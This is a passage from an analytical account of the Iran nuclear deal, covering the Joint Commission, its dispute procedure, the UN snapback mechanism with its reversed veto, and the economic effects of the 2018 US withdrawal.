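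The United States judged sanctions relief by the sanctions it had lifted, while Iran judged it by how much business came back. That depended on private banks, which no government could order to lend. Part of the shortfall came from Iran's own economy. The IMF described Iranian banks as weak and short of capital, and in June 2017 borrowers were behind on more than 11 percent of the banks' loans. Years of sanctions had probably made the bad loans worse, but American policy was not their only cause.

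### A ten-year loan under a 120-day waiver

Suppose that in 2016 a European bank is considering a ten-year loan of $100 million to an Iranian petrochemical company, with the whole sum due at the end. The loan is legal while the American waivers last. The United States would have to renew the shortest waiver thirty times before the company repays, and the ten years include three US presidential elections.

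If the bank puts the chance that a president lets the waiver lapse at 1 percent on each renewal date, the chance that all thirty renewals go through is 0.99 to the thirtieth power, or about 74 percent. If a lapse would cost the bank 40 percent of its money, because the company could no longer send payments through ordinary banks, the bank must charge about 1.2 percentage points of extra interest a year to break even. If it puts the chance of a lapse at 5 percent, it needs about 6 points, more than many projects could afford. The calculation leaves out any American fine. The risk would actually be concentrated around changes of president, but a ten-year lender could not avoid those.

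Oil sales recovered much faster than investment, partly because a trader who buys a cargo of oil and pays within ninety days can finish the deal during one waiver. Iran also already had the wells and the customers. The IMF reported in 2018 that foreign direct investment was arriving more slowly than expected and attributed this to uncertainty.

The deal protected existing contracts against the return of UN sanctions, but not American ones. Under paragraph 37, restored UN sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that firms had already signed, provided the work was consistent with the deal and the UN resolutions. Past American administrations had usually given foreign firms time to wind down their business, and the Congressional Research Service expected the same again. A few months would let a trader complete a shipment, but a lender in the third year of a ten-year loan would have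 to sell the debt at a loss or hope that the borrower could repay early.

The easier the relief was to withdraw, the better it protected Washington against Iranian cheating, but the less willing banks were to lend to Iran. Their reluctance also weakened the American threat to reimpose sanctions, because Iran had less to lose if it had attracted little long-term investment. Longer waivers would have reduced the problem. So would a promise that lenders could collect on existing loans after sanctions returned, though Iran would then have kept the use of that money even if it had broken the deal.

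## Who judged complaints that a party had broken the deal?

The eight parties judged complaints themselves, and they set up no court and named no arbitrator. Any of them, including Iran, could take a complaint to the Joint Commission, where each had one vote. Because most decisions needed consensus, the accused party could block a finding against itself.

### How the Joint Commission worked

Under the EEAS's *Annex IV*, the EU's foreign policy chief or a deputy coordinated the Commission. It met every three months in Vienna, New York or Geneva, and within a week if any participant asked. Its work was confidential unless the members decided otherwise, so the exemptions of January 2016 could stay secret for most of that year.

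Much of the Commission's routine work was approving Iranian activities. Iran needed its approval for the final design of the Arak reactor, large hot cells, mechanical tests of new types of centrifuge and exports of enrichment equipment. It also needed approval to use certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras for non-nuclear purposes, because they could also be used to design a weapon. Deciding by consensus suited these requests, since a deadlock left Iran at the limit it had already accepted, but it suited complaints much less well because a deadlock over a breach left the breach in place.

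Three working groups handled the details. One oversaw the redesign of the Arak reactor. China and the United States led it at first, and Britain took over the American role after the United States left the deal.

A second group reviewed purchases. Any government that wanted to let a firm sell Iran goods on the international nuclear control lists had to submit a proposal. The seven states in the deal had up to 30 working days to consider it, while the EU coordinated but had no vote. If nobody objected by then, the group recommended approval. After an objection, two members could refer the sale to the full Commission, which could approve it only by consensus, so one government could stop a sale. Under Resolution 2231, a recommendation to approve stood unless the UN Security Council voted to reject it within five working days. A seller could expect an answer in about ten weeks at most, and no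 ministry could hold up a sale simply by failing to reply.

The third group heard Iran's complaints that some remaining measure was blocking its sanctions relief. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Practical Arrangements for the Working Group on Implementation of Sanctions Lifting* (2016) sets out the procedure. Iran and the government concerned first consulted each other for 30 working days, or longer if both agreed. The group then had another 30 working days, after which any participant could take the matter to the full Commission. Iran might therefore wait twelve weeks before the Commission heard its complaint. Neither the group nor the Commission could order a government to lift a measure.

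### Five votes and 24 days for access to a suspect site

The negotiators made an exception to consensus for disputes over inspections. If the IAEA suspected nuclear work at a site Iran had not declared, it would first ask Iran to explain. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, and Iran could propose another way of settling the question. The two sides had 14 days from the request to agree. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise what Iran should do, by consensus or by five votes. Iran then had three days to do it, so the process could take at most 24 days from the request.

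The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had exactly the five votes required, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access to a site even if they voted together. After the United States left in May 2018, seven participants remained but the rule still required five votes, so the four Western members would have needed Russia or China to join them.

Critics in 2015 thought 24 days gave Iran too long to clean up. Specialists including Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspections, worried that Iran could quickly dismantle small operations. The Obama administration's energy secretary, the nuclear physicist Ernest Moniz, replied that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. An earlier case supported him on uranium. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a Kalaye Electric Company workshop for months while it renovated the building, but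 the samples they eventually took still contained particles of enriched uranium.

Iran's clean-up at Parchin supported the critics, because the suspected work there involved conventional explosives and inspectors could not settle the matter afterwards. A 24-day delay would probably not have hidden an enrichment plant, but it could have been long enough to empty a room of computers or test equipment. The gap was therefore in detecting work on the explosive parts of a bomb, and a somewhat shorter deadline would not have closed it.

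Relying on the Additional Protocol alone was also slower than critics sometimes implied. Under the protocol, inspectors can ask to visit a location at 24 hours' notice, but there is no deadline for resolving a dispute over a refusal. The deal added a deadline, but it ran only from the request for access, not from the earlier request for an explanation. If Iran defied the Commission, the other governments still had to go through the general dispute procedure. That could add 35 days, and then 30 more at the Security Council, so sanctions might return only 89 days after inspectors had asked to enter.

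The deadline made no difference in the one prominent refusal that followed. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two places where it suspected past nuclear activity, and Iran refused. The agency pursued the matter under the Additional Protocol and through its own board, and Iran agreed to let inspectors in only in late August, about seven months later. There is no public record of any government asking the Joint Commission for a five-vote decision.

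### The dispute procedure, step by step

For every other kind of breach, the participants had the dispute resolution mechanism in paragraph 36 of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

| Stage | Who considered the complaint | Time allowed | Could it run longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hearing | Senior officials in the Joint Commission | 15 days | Yes, by consensus |
| Ministers | Foreign ministers, if any participant referred it to them | 15 days | Yes, by consensus |
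| Advisory Board (alongside the ministers or in their place) | Three people, if the accuser or the accused asked for them | 15 days to give an opinion | No provision |
| Final review | The Joint Commission, with the Board's opinion before it | 5 days | No |

The ministers and the Advisory Board could work at the same time, so the full procedure took 35 days unless someone extended it. Each side in the dispute would appoint one of the Board's three members, and the third would be independent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, describes the Board as a source of second opinions, mainly on technical matters. Its opinion was not binding. Curtis and Lincy (2020) point out in *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism* that the deal gave no method for choosing the independent member. Two governments already accusing each other of bad faith would have had to agree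 on a neutral person within days.

A complainant that was still dissatisfied after the required 35 days of talks could stop carrying out its own commitments "in whole or in part", notify the Security Council, or do both. It had to consider the breach to be significant non-performance, a term the parties had not defined, but it did not need anyone else to agree. A government that went to the Council had to describe its good-faith efforts to use the earlier steps, and its notice would start snapback.

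This last step was of no use to Iran. Curtis and Lincy note that American and European negotiators had designed the mechanism to respond to Iranian violations, and that an Iranian complaint to the Council could have ended with sanctions on Iran returning. Iran's only practical remedy was to stop complying, which was also the action most likely to provoke a complaint from the other side.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank that campaigned against the deal, had a different objection. Its paper *The “Snapback” of UN Sanctions on Iran* (2020) describes the mechanism as dependent on consensus and likely to meet "endless delays". This is only partly right. The participants needed consensus to resolve a complaint in the Commission or to extend a deadline, but not to move to the next stage. A complainant could therefore refuse every extension and reach the Security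 Council in 35 days. Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back* explains that, if the participants agreed, they could extend the deadlines as often and for as long as they liked. The only safeguard against abuse was a general duty of good faith.

### Iran's complaints about the United States

Iran first brought a serious complaint against the United States in December 2016, when Congress extended the Iran Sanctions Act. The Commission met in Vienna the next month at Iran's request. The American side said the extension would not affect the relief Iran was receiving, because the administration would keep waiving the penalties. Iran did not take the complaint further. The United States was still taking part in the Commission, and its officials could give an assurance that Iran could check over the following months.

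The 2018 complaint was much harder to deal with. Iran's Foreign Ministry (2025) says Iran invoked paragraph 36 in a letter of 10 May 2018, two days after Trump announced the American withdrawal. Senior officials from the remaining participants met on 25 May, 15 days after the letter, and their foreign ministers met on 6 July. The ministers made eleven commitments meant to make up for the lost relief, but Iran says none produced a practical result. The last American sanctions returned on 5 November, and the next day Iran wrote that it had exhausted the procedure. It waited until May 2019 to stop observing some of the deal's limits.

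Britain, France and Germany denied that Iran had used the complaint mechanism in paragraph 36 in 2018, and said it first did so in July 2020. If they were right, Iran skipped a required step before it cut back its compliance. Curtis and Lincy think the text favours the European view, but the evidence seems more evenly balanced. Any participant could call a meeting without alleging a breach, so the 2018 meetings do not prove that Iran had lodged a formal complaint. But the deal did not prescribe a form for complaints, and the meetings followed the order in paragraph 36, first officials and then ministers. The ministers' joint statement also referred to "unresolved issues" arising from the American withdrawal, which is close to the paragraph's wording.

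Iran also relied on paragraph 26, which contained its warning about restored sanctions and did not require any procedure first. The other parties had recorded Iran's position without endorsing it, so the paragraph did not settle the matter. But it gave Iran an argument that did not depend on the letter of 10 May.

No official or committee had the power to rule on whether Iran had started the dispute mechanism. The Europeans argued that the other participants had never recognised Iran's complaint. Iran replied that the European complaint of 2020 had not been recognised either, since Russia had rejected it. This mattered because Iran regarded its own breaches as a lawful remedy and argued that nobody could bring a complaint against a remedy. On that view, the first party to complain could excuse its later breaches, but the deal provided no way to establish who had complained first.

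### The European complaint of January 2020

On 5 January 2020 Iran announced that it would no longer observe any limit on the number of centrifuges it operated, its fifth reduction in compliance since the previous May. Nine days later Britain, France and Germany referred the matter to the Joint Commission. They said they still regretted the American withdrawal, wanted to keep the deal and were not joining the American campaign of economic pressure. Russia and China criticised the referral. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, rejected it in a letter of 29 January, saying the three countries were trying to use a procedure against Iran that Iran had already completed.

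The 15 days never ran out, because on 24 January the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, extended the talks, citing "the complexity of the issues involved". On 4 February he said he would continue postponing the deadline to keep the deal alive. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, record that the extension had no specific end date.

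The Europeans had good reason to stop there, because if the complaint reached the Security Council, the United States could veto any resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. Curtis and Lincy thought that the E3 might still put some pressure on Iran by holding the threat in reserve. There is little sign that this worked. Iran kept adding to its uranium stockpile during 2020, and a government that has said publicly that it does not want to carry out a threat cannot expect the threat to achieve much. The open-ended extension also left unclear whether the procedure had ended or was only paused, and in 2025 Iran, Russia and China argued that the E3 had never completed it.

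Iran made its own referral in July 2020, this time against the three European governments. Two weeks earlier, the IAEA's board had adopted a European draft calling on Iran to admit inspectors to the two disputed sites. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *Iran Triggers Dispute Resolution Mechanism Under JCPOA* that no details of Iran's concerns were available. The Commission published no finding on either side's complaint.

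### The Advisory Board that never met

Neither the E3 nor Iran ever took a case to the Advisory Board, though either the accuser or the accused could have asked for it. Curtis and Lincy found no step towards a referral by late February 2020, and no government has announced an appointment to the board since.

One likely reason is that the facts were not in dispute. Iran announced its breaches and IAEA inspectors measured them, while the United States declared that it was leaving. Three experts could have added little on either point. They could have given a useful opinion on whether Iran had properly started the mechanism in 2018, and the Security Council had said it would take any such opinion into account. But that complaint was against the United States, which no longer attended the Commission and probably would not have appointed a member, and the deal had no rule for filling an empty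 seat.

### Technical questions and political ones

The Commission worked best when all its members wanted the deal to continue and the question had a technical answer. It decided how to count uranium trapped in waste and which hot cells Iran could keep, and it gave Iran a lawful route for buying controlled equipment. Chinese and Iranian companies signed the first contracts for redesigning the Arak reactor in April 2017. Without such decisions, small disagreements over wording could have grown into accusations of breach.

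After the United States withdrew, the remaining members of the Joint Commission could meet, regret the decision and promise Iran new ways to trade, but they could not lift American penalties or make a European bank ignore them. A court would have had the same problem, because the deal was a political commitment and the United States had not agreed to obey any judge. A ruling might still have been useful, because it would have established publicly who had broken the deal first, which Iran and the Europeans were still arguing about seven years later.

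The United States did give up some influence by leaving the deal. It lost its vote on Iran's purchases, its joint leadership of the Arak project and the fifth Western vote on access to suspect sites. After that, to stop a sale the Commission had approved, it had to win a vote in the Security Council, where Russia or China could veto.

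## How could one state restore UN sanctions despite a veto?

The Security Council can adopt a resolution only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. Under these rules, a government that wanted to punish Iran for breaking the deal would have had to propose new sanctions, which Russia or China could have blocked. Resolution 2231 kept the voting rules but had the Council vote, after a complaint, on whether to keep the old sanctions lifted. If that proposal failed, the sanctions would return, so a veto would end Iran's relief instead of protecting it. Sievers and Daws record that some Council diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto", and it is also known as a reverse veto.

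### The rules in paragraphs 10 to 14

Paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 lists the deal's eight parties as "JCPOA participants" and encourages them to settle disputes through the deal's own procedures (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). Paragraph 11 gave any "JCPOA participant State" the right to complain, which meant seven countries, because the EU is not a state. In *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015), the legal scholar Jean Galbraith suggests that leaving out the EU made little practical difference, since Britain, France and Germany could each complain for themselves. The list named the United States and made no provision for its leaving the deal, so the United States claimed in 2020 that it could still use snapback.

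The complaining state had to believe that an issue amounted to "significant non-performance" of the deal, a term that nobody defined. As FDD points out, that state made the assessment itself. Few governments would have called Iran's brief excess of heavy water in February 2016 significant, but the text set no threshold that ruled it out.

Only a breach of the nuclear deal itself could justify snapback. Resolution 2231 separately restricted Iran's trade in arms and missiles, and in 2022 Western governments accused Iran of violating those limits by selling drones to Russia. *Snapback Sanctions on Iran* (Rome and Dugit-Gros, 2022) concludes that such a violation was not in itself grounds for snapback.

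After a complaint, the Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Any member could propose one. If none did within ten days, the Council's president, a post that rotates monthly among the members, had to submit one and put it to a vote before the 30 days ended. This duty mattered most to Iran's supporters, because without a vote the sanctions would return. The Council also said it intended to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from the Advisory Board, but members could vote as they liked.

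If the draft failed, paragraph 12 brought back "all of the provisions" of the six resolutions the Council had adopted between 2006 and 2010, starting at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. These included an arms embargo with no end date, a ban on work on missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and a demand that Iran suspend all enrichment. The special channel for nuclear purchases would close, and the restored sanctions would not lapse on Termination Day.

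The Council had ended seven resolutions in January 2016, but paragraph 12 restored only six. The seventh, from June 2015, had extended the mandate of the experts who monitored the sanctions. Sievers and Daws expected the old sanctions committee to return and thought the Council would probably appoint a new panel of experts, but Resolution 2231 did not explicitly provide for either.

Under paragraph 13, Iran and the other parties were to keep trying to settle the problem during the 30 days. Relief would continue if the complaining state told the Council that they had settled it. The Council also noted Iran's statement that it would treat any return of the old sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. It did not endorse the statement, but every government that considered a complaint knew of Iran's threat.

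Some cooperation would remain lawful even after snapback. The parties could still take Iran's surplus enriched uranium in exchange for natural uranium, and help convert the Arak reactor and the two isotope cascades at Fordow. The drafters evidently allowed this cooperation because it left Iran with less material for a bomb.

Paragraph 14 repeated the deal's protection for existing contracts, which applied only if the work was also consistent with the earlier UN resolutions. Read literally, that condition removed much of the protection. A firm that had won approval to sell Iran enrichment equipment could not have finished the job, because the old resolutions banned such sales. The paragraph did more to reassure ordinary traders, whose business the old resolutions had mostly allowed. Paragraph 15 added that the Council would not penalise firms for lawful business they had done before snapback.

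### Three complaints and their votes

If the United States had complained in 2017, while it was still in the deal, it could have vetoed the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief. The sanctions would then have returned even if the other fourteen members had voted for relief. Galbraith quotes President Obama telling Americans in August 2015 that "America can trigger snapback on our own".

Germany was in a weaker position because it has no permanent seat and votes in the Council only when it has been elected to a term. If Germany had complained alone, sanctions would have returned only if a permanent member vetoed the draft resolution to continue relief or at least seven members withheld their support. Describing snapback as a power that any one participant could use alone is therefore slightly too strong, although it is accurate for the five permanent members.

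Snapback could restore sanctions even if most of the Council sided with Iran. Under the ordinary rules a single veto could block new sanctions, but under snapback Iran needed nine votes in favour of keeping sanctions lifted and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Abstentions counted against Iran because they made it harder to reach nine. As Sievers and Daws note, this gave the ten elected members a say that most commentators had overlooked.

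| Vote on keeping the sanctions lifted | Result |
|---|---|
| 14 for, the United States against | Sanctions return, because of the veto |
| 14 for, Germany against as an elected member | Relief continues |
| 8 for, none against, 7 abstentions | Sanctions return, because the draft is one vote short |
| 9 for, 3 elected members against, 3 permanent members abstaining | Relief continues |

The draft could therefore fail without a veto. In September 2025 it received only four votes in favour, according to Mishra's *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*.

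The sanctions would return "unless the Security Council decides otherwise", so members could also agree on something else, such as a delay. Russia and China proposed a six-month extension of the deal in the same month, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). Any such resolution also needed nine votes and no veto, so an accuser that was a permanent member could block it.

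Russia or China might have tried to stop a complaint by asking the Council to rule it invalid as a procedural matter, which the Council decides by nine votes with no veto. FDD argued that the accuser could respond with a "double veto", first vetoing the classification of the motion as procedural and then vetoing the motion itself. This argument assumed that opponents would put the matter to a vote. When the United States tried snapback in 2020, the Council's president instead said that it had no standing to do so.

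### Thirty days or sixty-five

A state that first went through the deal's dispute procedure needed at least 65 days to restore the sanctions.

| Step | Full path | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the Joint Commission | Day 0 | Skipped |
| End of talks between officials and ministers, and of the final review | Day 35 | Skipped |
| Notification to the Security Council | Day 35 | Day 0 |
| President must submit a draft if nobody else has | Day 45 | Day 10 |
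| Sanctions return unless the Council has voted to keep them lifted | Day 65 | Day 30 |

Either path would have taken less than a fifth of the one-year breakout time the deal was meant to maintain. After Iran's breakout time fell to about a week in 2022, even the direct path was too slow to interrupt an attempt to make material for a bomb, so snapback could serve only as a penalty.

Governments disagreed about whether the direct path was legitimate. The deal required a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to use the dispute procedure, but the resolution only encouraged the parties to use it. Paragraph 11 of the resolution mentioned only the notification and the 30 days. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *7488th meeting* (2015), where the vote took place, US ambassador Samantha Power told the members that if any participant believed Iran was violating its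 commitments, "we can trigger a process" that would reinstate the sanctions. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, spoke of a "reliable filter" and said that the Joint Commission would consider all disputes collectively.

The wording of paragraph 11 favours Power's account, since the Council's binding decision set no other condition for a complaint. But a government that skipped the Commission would have ignored a procedure it had negotiated. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) describes how Iran, Russia and China made a version of this objection in 2025.

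### Where the idea came from

Wendy Sherman, the lead American negotiator, said Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov was "quite central" to working out what she described as an inverted vote (Russia Matters, *Top 'Iran Deal' Negotiator Sees Limits to US-Russian Cooperation*, 2017). The United States wanted to restore the sanctions on its own and also keep its veto. Suspending the veto for votes on Iran would have met neither aim, because Washington would have given up its own veto and still needed nine votes to restore the sanctions. The inverted vote let every permanent member keep its veto but prevented Russia and China from using theirs to protect Iran.

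Russia made it a condition that the deal set no precedent. Sherman said Moscow feared that other governments might one day try to impose the same inspections on Russia. Paragraph 27 of the resolution states that the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, also objected, calling snapback a "harmful precedent" that could be used to defeat the veto of all five permanent members, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the website for Sievers and Daws's handbook.

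After the sanctions returned in 2025, Lavrov gave a different account, attributing the mechanism to direct talks between Kerry and Mohammad Javad Zarif, then Iran's foreign minister (*Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov’s remarks and answers to media questions*, Iran Watch, 2025). He called it "exotic" and a "trap", and said Iran had accepted it because it was confident that it would never break the deal. According to Iran International, Zarif replied that "Lavrov is lying" and that the proposal had come from Russia and France.

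According to NIAC's *Zarif and Lavrov*, Zarif also said that snapback had replaced a worse Russian and French plan, which would have suspended the UN sanctions for only six months at a time. He recalled that when he objected, Kerry answered that the proposal came from "your friend Lavrov". Over ten years, the plan would have required about twenty renewals. If each had needed a Council vote, any permanent member could have ended the relief with a veto, without accusing Iran of anything, and foreign banks would have faced another short deadline besides the American waivers. Snapback was better for Iran because relief continued until a state complained.

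Sherman's account of the voting formula is probably the most reliable, because she gave it in January 2017, before anyone had used snapback or needed to avoid blame for it. Kerry and Zarif may still have settled the final terms between them, so Lavrov may have been right about the last stage of the talks while leaving out his own part in them.

### Older rules that reversed a vote

Legal scholars had discussed a related problem long before the Iran talks. The Security Council normally needs a new resolution to end an old one, so a single permanent member can keep sanctions in force after every other member has turned against them. The United States did this with the sanctions on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1993 the law professor David Caron called this power the "reverse veto", a phrase later used in a different sense. He proposed that the Council write into a resolution easier voting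 rules for ending it. Galbraith (2015) recounts in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* that a lawyer at one permanent member's mission gave the idea a "quick and dismissive" reception.

Caron wanted to let a large majority of the Council end a resolution, which would have strengthened the elected members. Snapback gave this power mainly to the permanent members. Galbraith calls a clause like snapback a trigger termination, and describes it by who may use it, what standard they must apply and how long it takes to work. Under Resolution 2231, any of seven states could trigger snapback if it believed there was significant non-performance, and snapback took effect after 30 days.

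The Council had used narrower triggers before. In 1995 it arranged for sanctions on the former Yugoslavia to end a fixed time after the UN secretary-general reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords. In 1999 it imposed sanctions on the Taliban that would end once the secretary-general reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden. In both cases the trigger was a UN official's report of an event that anyone could check. Galbraith believes that Resolution 2231 was the first to give this kind of trigger to individual states.

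The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers a closer parallel to the reversed vote. Under the earlier trade agreement, the GATT, a panel's ruling on a trade dispute took effect only if governments agreed unanimously, so the loser could block it. The WTO reversed this rule, according to *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* (2012), so a ruling now stands unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. Some of the Security Council's own sanctions committees have occasionally used a similar rule to avoid deadlock.

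In both systems enforcement is the default, and the state that wants it can usually prevent the others from stopping it. But at the WTO, independent panellists hear both sides and write a ruling before the reversed vote, whereas Resolution 2231 required only one government's allegation. The WTO also shows that a reversed vote protects only the step it applies to. Governments still appointed its appeal judges by consensus, so the United States could block new appointments until, in December 2019, the appeals body could no longer hear cases. After that, a government that lost before a panel could stall the ruling by appealing.

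### Limits that were visible in 2015

Snapback imposed the same penalty for every breach. All six resolutions returned together, and they prohibited most of the nuclear work that the deal allowed. If a government had used snapback over a small excess of heavy water, Iran would have had to stop enriching uranium or violate the restored resolutions, even if it observed every limit in the deal. Iran had also said that it would then stop performing its commitments, so that government would probably have lost the inspections and uranium limits it was trying to protect. Rome and Dugit-Gros compare snapback to an emergency stop button. A penalty this severe could deter a rush to build a bomb, but it was of little use against gradual breaches, because at each step the other governments had more to lose by ending the deal than by tolerating another small breach. The Council could have agreed on a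 milder response, but only with nine votes and no veto.

The text also provided no independent check on the accuser, which did not have to wait for the IAEA to report a violation or for the Advisory Board to give an opinion. Galbraith thought the standard was still lawful, "though with little room to spare", because the accuser had to believe in good faith that there was a breach. On this reading, if a complaint was demonstrably made in bad faith, other states could treat Resolution 2231 as still in force and would have a legal basis for refusing to apply the old sanctions. But each government would decide for itself whether the accuser was sincere, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about which sanctions were binding.

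Galbraith accepted that this deal needed a low threshold but recommended higher ones for most later resolutions. Galbraith suggested requiring two permanent members to agree that a specific standard had been met, or letting the secretary-general decide, with more discretion and the ability to act within a week. The United States would have been unlikely to accept either in 2015, because Obama was defending the deal at home by stressing that Washington could act alone.

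Snapback could only restore sanctions on Iran, no matter who broke the deal. It therefore made the threat against Iran more believable, but not the American promise of relief.

The last limit on snapback was that it would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Some of Iran's commitments ran longer, including the 3.67 percent cap on enrichment, which lasted until January 2031. On the day of the vote on the resolution, France's ambassador told the Council that it must be prepared to reinstate sanctions "over the next 15 years". For the last five of those years, the Council would have needed an ordinary resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

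The deadline also changed incentives before it arrived. A government had to complain by mid-August 2025 to use the full procedure, or give notice by mid-September if it went straight to the Council. After that, Iran could break its remaining commitments without fear of snapback. As the deadline neared, governments that had put off a complaint for years because it would destroy the deal had to choose between using the power and losing it, even if talks with Iran were still going on.

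## What happened when the United States left the deal?

The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018 without taking a complaint to the Joint Commission. The text did not require it to allege a breach first. In *What You Should Know about “Snapback”*, former American ambassadors Pickering and Luers (2020) argue that this American default set off Iran's later defaults.

### Iran's record in May 2018

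By mid-2018 the IAEA had told the Security Council eleven times that Iran was carrying out its commitments, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Report of the Secretary-General*. On 14 May, six days after the United States withdrew, the IAEA found that Iran had 123.9 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The limit was 202.8 kilograms, the amount of uranium in 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas. Iran also held 120.3 tonnes of heavy water against a limit of 130. It had not enriched uranium above the 3.67 percent limit, and the Fordow enrichment plant held no uranium.

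The inspectors were well placed to know whether Iran was complying. In March 2018 the IAEA had some 2,000 seals on Iranian material and equipment, and its staff spent a combined 3,000 days a year in the country. Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, said they had reached every site they needed to visit. In his May report he mildly criticized Iran, saying that "timely and proactive cooperation" over access would increase confidence. The agency was also still asking about Iran's plans for nuclear-powered ships and assessing whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material.

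Trump objected mainly to what the deal allowed. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Trump (2018) said that Iran could come close to a bomb "even if Iran fully complies", because the limits would expire. He complained that the deal did not cover ballistic missiles or Iran's support for armed groups abroad, and that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. He also pointed to Iranian documents on past weapons work that Israel had published the week before. *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (UN News, 2018) noted that he did not claim Iran was violating the deal. The memorandum he signed that day did mention that Iran had twice exceeded the heavy-water limit in 2016.

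Trump's point about expiry had merit, since the deal let breakout time shrink in its later years. The Israeli documents undermined Iran's denials, but the IAEA's 2015 findings had already contradicted them. He wanted a different bargain, which was not available through the dispute procedure. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany expressed "regret and concern" and said they would honour the deal, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Trump Withdraws from the Iran Nuclear Deal*.

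### Ninety days, then 180

The administration revoked the waivers and replaced them with temporary ones to give companies time to leave Iran. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, set out the timetable in its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Re-Imposition of Sanctions* (2018).

| Deadline | Business that exposed foreign firms to penalties afterwards | American permissions that ended |
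|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2018 | Helping Iran's government to buy dollar banknotes; trade in gold, steel, aluminium and coal; large dealings in rials or Iranian government debt; supplying the car industry | Imports of Iranian carpets and food; sales of passenger aircraft |
| 4 November 2018 | Buying oil and petrochemicals; dealing with the central bank, ports or shipping lines; insurance; payment messaging for Iranian banks; work in the energy sector | Trade with Iran by foreign subsidiaries of American companies |

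Foreign firms could still collect payment after the deadlines for goods they had delivered before them, if they had signed the contract before 8 May. Foreign banks could collect on existing loans on the same terms. No payment could involve an American or pass through the American financial system. A bank with a ten-year loan could lawfully keep collecting repayments if it found another bank willing to process them.

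The French oil company Total left Iran even though France stayed in the deal. In July 2017, Total had agreed to develop part of South Pars, Iran's largest gas field, with a 50.1 percent share of the project. In May 2018, it announced that it would withdraw unless the United States gave the project a waiver. American banks took part in more than 90 percent of Total's financing, and American investors held more than 30 percent of its shares. It had over $10 billion invested in the United States and had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. The United States did not grant the waiver, and Total had withdrawn by August. France could keep its promise not to sanction Iran, but it could not protect Total from losing access to American finance.

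The payment network SWIFT is based in Belgium and operates under EU law, but it too suspended some Iranian banks in November 2018.

### Oil, prices and growth

Iran's oil exports rose at first, probably because customers were stocking up before the November deadline. Exports of crude oil and condensate, a very light oil that comes up with natural gas, peaked in June 2018 at about 2.7 million barrels a day, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA 2018). They were already falling by September.

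The United States then let eight large importers keep buying Iranian oil for six months, according to ESMAP, an energy programme at the World Bank. When those exemptions ended in May 2019, exports dropped below half a million barrels a day. Peterson and Dunn (2021), in *Iran's crude oil production fell to an almost 40-year low in 2020*, estimate that Iran exported more than 2.5 million barrels a day in 2017 and less than 0.4 million in 2020. The pandemic accounts for part of the fall in 2020. More than half of Iran's remaining exports went to China, much of it relabelled as Malaysian, Omani or Iraqi oil. Sales later recovered to roughly 2 million barrels a day, nearly all to China and at a discount, according to EPRINC's *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes*. That recovery came too late to affect Iran's decisions in 2019.

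Inflation rose from about 10 percent in the financial year before the withdrawal to about 30 percent in the next and about 35 percent in the one after. The economist Shahrokh Fardoust calculates in *Iran Under Sanctions* that real income per head fell by about 14 percent over 2018 and 2019, more than twice the pace of the decline between 2012 and 2015. Since Iran's population was growing by a little over 1 percent a year, the whole economy must have been shrinking by 5 or 6 percent a year.

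Not all of that loss came from sanctions, and economists have tried to separate the causes. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (Laudati and Pesaran, 2021) turns the number of reports about sanctions on Iran in six leading newspapers into an index from 0 to 1. The index's median was 0.16 for 1989 to 2020, 0.11 while the deal was working and 0.63 after the United States left. The paper estimates how Iran's quarterly growth responded to the index, allowing for world growth and other outside influences.

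Moving the sanctions index from 0 to 1 would eventually lower growth by an estimated 3.1 percentage points a quarter. At the median of 0.16, the loss is about half a point a quarter, or 2 points a year. Iran grew by about 3 percent a year over the period and might have managed 4 or 5 percent without sanctions. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that allows for a loss at the median of anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.6 points a year. At the post-2018 median of 0.63, the estimated loss is nearly 8 points a year, enough to turn growth of 4 or 5 percent into a contraction of about 3 percent. The actual contraction was deeper, so either the index understates the sanctions in this episode or other problems made the contraction worse.

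Sanctions did much of their damage through the exchange rate. In the model, the rial falls in the same quarter that sanctions tighten, and a 1 percent fall raises consumer prices by about 0.16 percent almost at once because Iran imports so many goods. Laudati and Pesaran still blame domestic mismanagement for most of Iran's chronic inflation, which averaged 14.5 percent a year even under a president who sought better relations with the West.

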